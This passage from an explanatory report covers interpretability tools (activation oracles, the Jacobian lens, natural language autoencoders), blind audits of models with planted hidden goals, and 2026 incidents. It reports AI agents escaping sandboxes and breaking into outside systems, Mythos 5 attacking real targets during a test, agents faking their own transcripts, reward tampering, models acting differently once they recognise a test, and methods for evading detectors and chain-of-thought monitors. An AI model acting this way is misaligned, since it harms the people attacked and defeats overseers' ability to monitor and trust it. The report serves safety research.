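Researchers tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed an encoded instruction that it was trained not to reveal. The oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent. The oracle's training had not included activations from these fine-tuned models, so what it had learned generalised to them.

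Oracles did worse when other researchers tried them on new tasks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning were vague. Oracles are also trained to recover neighbouring words, so they can seem to read a model's thoughts when they have only recovered those words.

To separate the two, the researchers collected 54 short passages that a model might write whether or not its prompt contained all the facts the model needed. The words were the same in both situations, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave both situations the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It did better when the researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, and detected the change before it was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better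 training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies.

The question can also mislead an oracle. For example, asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings could change their own oracles' scores by 10 per cent. An NLA isn't asked a question, so it is better suited to the start of an investigation, when nobody knows what to ask.

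### What an activation disposes a model to say

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of single neurons, can also read a whole activation. It doesn't need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in $h_\ell(t)$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change $f(u)$, the final residual stream at that position or a later one, $u$. They then average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

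$$J_\ell = \underset{u \ge t}{\text{average}} \;\, \frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and turns the result into token scores, as Shone and Dunlap did with a neuron's output vector. These scores rank the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to a single prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To get from webs to "eight", a model has to go through "spider", and the lens is a way to look for that step when the model doesn't write it down.

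For each prompt, calculating the matrix takes one backward pass through the model per number in the stream, according to *Anthropic's J-lens*. With 1,000 prompts and a stream of 4,000 numbers, that is 4 million passes, although software can run several at once. Reading an activation afterwards takes little computation.

The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also misses processing that the model can't easily put into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representation of "Spanish" that the lens reads. Claude then answered a question that depended on the language with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. Some other part of the model was representing the language in a way the lens did not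 show.

| Tool | What it needs | What it gives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model, guesses to start from, and long training | Paragraphs about one activation | Anything that does little to help reconstruction |
| Activation oracle | One copy of the model and about a million questions with answers | An answer to a chosen question | Anything nobody asks about |
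| Jacobian lens | Gradients from about 1,000 prompts | A ranked list of tokens | Phrases, early layers and automatic processing |

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that the training rewards a text only for containing enough information to identify an activation, and such a text can still describe the activation wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads a reader to exactly one book but gives very little information about its contents.

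Zhang and Turner (2026) showed in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* that this can happen. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another with deliberately false starting guesses. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were wrong. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and the last token matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

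Training does remove useless material. Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for Carthage's destruction to every starting guess, and it disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. But a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

### How often the text is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations contain many false statements about what the model was reading. Zhang and Turner report that in the Opus 4.6 results, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. The details are often wrong but related to the text's subject. For example, when a text was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

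The Anthropic team advises investigators to read for themes and to give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge compared each claim in an explanation with the original text. Another saw only the explanation and tried to pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

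| Model | Claims the text contradicted or didn't support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Most of the claims fail the check, but the explanations as a whole are very informative. The first column may make the explanations look less accurate than they are, because a correct report of a thought the model didn't write down would also count as unsupported. The two larger models have lower error rates, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

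More training of the same kind doesn't seem to make the claims more accurate. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, the share of correct claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

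Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the text correctly says "horizontal". Left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is the same as it would be without the text, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right", and the verbaliser earns a reward. With this method, most claims were still unsupported, but the share fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma and from 81 to 73 for Apertus, an open Swiss model.

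Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that an AI judge could verify. The reward made the explanations substantially more accurate when they used it briefly at the end of training, but it made them vague when they used it throughout. The judge could check claims about the text and its likely continuation, but it ignored claims about the model's inner state, the claims an auditor most needs to trust.

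### Comparing the tool with a good guesser

Barez and colleagues had warned that a tool for translating a model's internal activity into text might recover the input text and guess the rest of its description. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that such tools, called verbalisers, can do well on common benchmarks without any access to the model's internals.

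*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal silent reasoning. Three open models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, and the NLAs read the last activation before the answer. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The NLA's explanations contained something like a chain of reasoning for 16 per cent of those 45, and for only 1 of the 78 that Gemma got wrong.

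Even the successful explanations may have been guesses. When Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statement alone, the best of ten reconstructed the activation as well as the NLA's explanation did. They also wrote versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. Across these versions, guessing the average activation every time was more accurate than using any of the three NLAs. The open models may not do much silent reasoning, so these results don't show how well an NLA would work on a frontier model that does.

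Another demanding test is predicting what a model would do if its prompt were different. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits prompts and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other tools gave no advantage over reading the conversation for predicting these changes. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances.

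Their own experiments had a more favourable result. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from an NLA's explanations than from the text itself. The explanations therefore revealed knowledge that the model had but didn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. An NLA could be most valuable for the most capable system, because no stronger model could make the guesses from the text instead, but there would also be no stronger model to check the NLA against.

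### No mechanism, and perhaps no words

The verbaliser is itself a large neural network, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede this, and also that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They recommend using an NLA to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

Researchers used both an NLA and an attribution graph to study a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator's output. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. The attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that they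 influenced the answer more than the calculator's output did. The NLA was quicker to read, but the graph provided the evidence of how the model had reached its answer.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. In one test, a model was writing a couplet, and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the explanation has some connection to what drives the model's behaviour, although editing it is an unreliable way to change that behaviour.

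Some of what a model represents may have no equivalent in words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. The Anthropic team replies that this hasn't been an obstacle in its audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor who relied on an NLA would probably not notice what it left out.

Researchers are trying to overcome these limits by changing what the models learn. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to describe which of its parts affect an answer, using the results of experiments on a network's internals. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trains the studied model so that simple linear readers can recover specified facts from it. If developers needed the second approach for their largest systems, those systems would not be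 interpretable by default, because developers would have had to train them to be interpretable.

### A better instrument for investigators

NLAs give optimists part of what they wanted. The same method worked on Opus 4.6 and on much smaller models, without anyone having to label millions of features first. An investigator can get a hint about almost any activation in a large model, and the Russian case and the audit show that these hints can lead to causes that other tools miss. Since present methods now include NLAs, this much interpretability comes by default.

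The compute that NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs after the warm start. A company could use an NLA to read selected passages of worrying conversations, but monitoring all of a model's output in production would require a method that uses less compute.

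Olah had hoped to turn a network back into something like source code, which people could follow from input to output. An NLA describes the state at one point and leaves out the steps between that point and the next. Someone who reads "the user is Russian" still doesn't know what led to that inference or how it will affect the model's output. If the explanations never mention deception, the model may be honest, or the NLA may have left the deception out because mentioning it did little to improve the reconstruction.

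## Blind audits and use on deployed models

Current interpretability methods explain only part of any large model. Researchers can test whether that part is enough by giving investigators a model with an undisclosed flaw, or by using the methods on models that companies are about to release.

### Finding a planted flaw

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and another group tries to identify it. The first group knows the flaw, so it can score the other's answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in which teams with different access investigated a model trained with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models. AI agents later audited the same model with natural language autoencoders.

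An auditor who can search the training data may find documents describing the flaw, and so identify it without understanding the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their agents succeeded without the data, which is better evidence that the tools can extract information from the model itself.

A planted flaw may still be easier to find than one that develops by accident. This model had learned about the errors from documents about a single invented study, so it probably had a fairly unified concept of them for a tool to detect. Accidental flaws can have many small causes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview in February, after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The habit had spread from other training tasks where the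 prompt did include a reviewer. Anthropic later checked all the tasks in its training mix and flagged over 10 per cent for problems such as rewarding cheating or being broken.

A fairer test would use a model that learned its flaw from tasks like these. Anthropic built one by training a large model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Nobody wrote documents telling it to do so. But 80 bad tasks probably produce a stronger flaw than the few that reviewers miss, so this model too may be easier to audit than an ordinary one.

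Auditors in a blind game also know that there is something to find. If every model in the game has a flaw, the results can't show how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and an auditor finds it in 4 of them but also reports a hidden goal in 19 of the 95 sound models. Only 4 of the 23 reports are then correct. A company deciding whether to delay a release would need to know what share of reports are correct, and it can learn this only if the game includes models with no planted flaw.

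### When a model recognises the test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic used interpretability to study a flaw that nobody had planted in it. One test used 100 invented scenarios to tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself, and it never did. But it said in over 80 per cent of its responses that the scenario looked like a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

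Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the researchers investigated. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent a suspicion of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario", did the same for "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted:

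$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}$$

They then ran the test again, pushing the model away from one direction at a time at every token:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The researchers adjusted the strength $\alpha$ by hand, because a low value had no effect and a high one made the model incoherent. They left out garbled responses.

Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made the model misbehave again, at a rate of 8 to 9 per cent for the most effective and 0 to 5 per cent for most of the others. Ten randomly chosen features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had this effect.

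The effect varied between tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before the change | Highest rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It is the highest of 14 noisy results, and such a maximum tends to be too high. If all 14 directions had a true rate of 4 per cent and varied independently, there would be about an even chance of at least one reaching 8 per cent. The push may also have harmed the model's judgement. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, and the researchers suggest that it may have been taking every available action without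 considering the ethics.

People also disagree about what the result implies about the model's character. Nanda's December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a model that seemed perfectly aligned only because it had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic draws a milder conclusion, inferring that part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement during training came from recognising tests and part was genuine. Even with the most effective direction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the tempting scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same changes, sometimes misbehaving more than Sonnet 4. This supports Anthropic's inference, since the model became less sensitive to the changes over training, whereas one that had only learned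 to spot tests should have become more sensitive.

Simple tools were clearly enough for the experiment. In a separate set of longer audits, in which another AI system played the user, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the learned feature for fake or suspicious content. The other was the difference between the model's activations on the "fictional" and "real" prompts, which anyone with access to the activations can calculate in moments. The researchers scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so the results can't show which is better.

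Nanda concludes that the ambition of explaining whole networks had contributed nothing useful here. This slightly understates what the learned features contributed. Anthropic's researchers had found four of them by looking for features that became more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on, which gave evidence that training itself had strengthened the model's suspicion. Researchers can use a pair of prompts to measure such a suspicion only if they have already thought to look for it.

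### Google DeepMind changes its aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda's main examples included the Sonnet 4.5 case and the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. He says that for the first half of 2024 the team tried to improve the autoencoders' reconstruction scores and learned very little, because nobody knew what score would make an autoencoder useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison in which linear probes performed best.

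Models had also become good enough at recognising tests for researchers to study this behaviour, which was hardly possible a year earlier. Nanda argues that people who want to make AGI safe can now study many of the relevant behaviours directly, instead of guessing which general theory will be useful later. But the team found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

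Under the new approach, the team chooses a long-term goal, such as making future models believe they are not being tested, and then a task it can measure on a current model. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful. Nanda also wants them to investigate suspicious incidents. If a model put a serious security hole into the code that monitors it, the developer would need to know whether the model was confused or did it on purpose.

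Some commenters on the post objected that important discoveries seldom come from planning backwards from a goal. They argued that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for, and might have dropped it if he had insisted on results within ten years. They thought a field that only attempts modest reductions in risk would never find the theory that could solve the problem. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can add up to a large reduction in risk. One long-standing critic complained, by contrast, that the failure of the ambitious programme had been foreseeable for years.

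*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, raises a more practical problem. A proxy task can stop tracking the larger goal it stands for, and the review finds no clear procedure for noticing when this happens. In the Sonnet 4.5 results, for example, all 14 directions would have counted as successes if the researchers had measured only how seldom the model mentioned a test. But only some of them changed the model's behaviour, and the rest may have stopped it from voicing a suspicion it still had. The researchers avoided this mistake by measuring behaviour too. With a more capable model, they might not know what else to measure.

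This objection applies at least as much to the old approach. The reconstruction score was also a stand-in for understanding, and researchers spent months improving it before they checked it against anything. The argument about Newton is harder to answer, because nobody can measure the value of discoveries a team didn't make. The DeepMind team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time, and doesn't want everyone to stop doing it.

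### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to explain real misbehaviour by frontier models. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

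Reading text was enough to find these four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A natural language autoencoder would have to write about 240 billion tokens to describe just one activation from each of the 481 million transcripts.

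Text was less helpful for working out why the models had done it. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models then came across evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic suspected two failures, which it calls motivated reasoning (explaining the evidence away to carry on) and recklessness. Its researchers reran the models with small changes to the environment and used interpretability methods to inspect their internal state, to tell whether a model had knowingly ignored the evidence.

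If a model stops attacking when its surroundings look more real, researchers learn that appearances affect its decision, but not what it believed during the original incident. Its activations from that incident can provide evidence about what it believed. If they represented the target as real while the model was writing that everything was simulated, that would be evidence that it ignored what it knew. If they represented the target as simulated, the written explanation was probably sincere, and better test conditions might prevent a repeat. Both conclusions depend on the researchers' evidence that the direction they use to read the activations means "real" and not, for example, "detailed".

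AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), shows why the distinction matters. In simulated repeats of AISI's test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. You can find this contradiction by reading the text, without examining activations. But the text can't show whether the model had the harm in mind when it attacked, or only worked it out when asked.

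Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed. Lindsey, whose team studies the internals of Anthropic's models, says the team put significant work into this assessment and the one covering the other four incidents. He adds that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is the kind of question interpretability is meant to answer.

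The investigation at OpenAI had no such help. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days there and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful fakes. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in its 91-page report. The main model involved was a research model, and by then neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run it.

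Faked transcripts are also a problem for interpretability. Researchers who still have a model can usually recover its activations by running the original text through it again. But if the agent has altered the text, the recovered activations are not those from the actual run. To avoid this, a developer would have to record some readings during the run. Henry thinks it impractical to keep everything a model computes, so he suggests using detectors for a few chosen concepts.

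The incident also shows how much a developer can still learn from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the monitor it now uses to read its models' chains of thought, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

### Anthropic's turn to near-term work

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that his team, which had spent years trying to explain networks completely, was giving more attention to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

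One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going better, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The incidents were another reason, as was the prospect that written reasoning will reveal less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could get worse as the technology develops. Developers can also make written reasoning less revealing by accident. Anthropic discovered in the spring that a fraction of its training runs had rewarded or penalised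 models for what they wrote in their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

This makes even a mediocre internal monitor more valuable. Suppose a model writes down 95 per cent of its harmful plans, and a monitor that reads the text catches 90 per cent of those, or about 86 per cent of all the plans. Suppose also that a second monitor reads activations and catches 40 per cent of plans, whether or not the model writes them down.

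| Share of plans written down | Caught by reading text | Caught by both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 91% |
| 60% | 54% | 72% |

When the model writes down only 60 per cent of its plans, the internal monitor catches an extra 18 per cent of them instead of an extra 6, three times as many, although the monitor itself is no better. This calculation assumes that the internal monitor and the one that reads the model's text miss different plans. If the internal monitor works mainly by recovering the text the model has just written, it will miss the same plans as the text monitor, so adding it will help little.

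The internal monitor also has to keep working once models are under pressure to evade it. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers stopped a detector from catching any cases, though they needed access to the detector or control over the model's training. A company has that control when it trains its own models. Anthropic built a classifier to catch attempts to escape from a sandbox during training tasks, and designed it so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

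### Evidence about feasibility and about priorities

Two of the teams with the best access to frontier models have moved away from trying to explain those models completely. Both had the weights, plenty of computing power, years of experience and good reason to want the original plan to work. Their judgement is therefore evidence that the methods of 2023 to 2025 were not on course to explain a frontier model soon.

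The decisions by Lindsey's and Nanda's teams to set aside complete explanation are weaker evidence that nobody can achieve it. A team may set aside a feasible project because another is more urgent, and most of Lindsey's reasons are of this kind. The incidents and the decline of written reasoning would have justified near-term work even if complete explanation had been certain to succeed in ten years. The two decisions also weren't independent. Both teams had worked on sparse autoencoders and seen their limits, and the case that impressed Nanda came from Lindsey's team. Researchers at Goodfire, with much of the same evidence, decided in 2026 that the prospects for explaining networks neuron by neuron had improved.

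The practical results give firmer support to a narrower claim, that interpretability tools can be useful before researchers understand most of a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, researchers who understood very little of a frontier model changed what its developer could conclude from a safety test, using a method simple enough to apply to the next model. Anthropic's monitors show that reading activations is affordable in production, at least for some purposes. Neither result shows how often these tools miss flaws. A company can reasonably run a monitor that misses half of all misbehaviour if its other monitors miss different things, so the use of a monitor is weak evidence of how much of the model it can read.

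<!-- Gap against the brief: the results of the Marks et al. (2025) auditing game (which teams found the goal, and how) are missing. The research tool blocked that paper, and they have not been filled in from memory. -->
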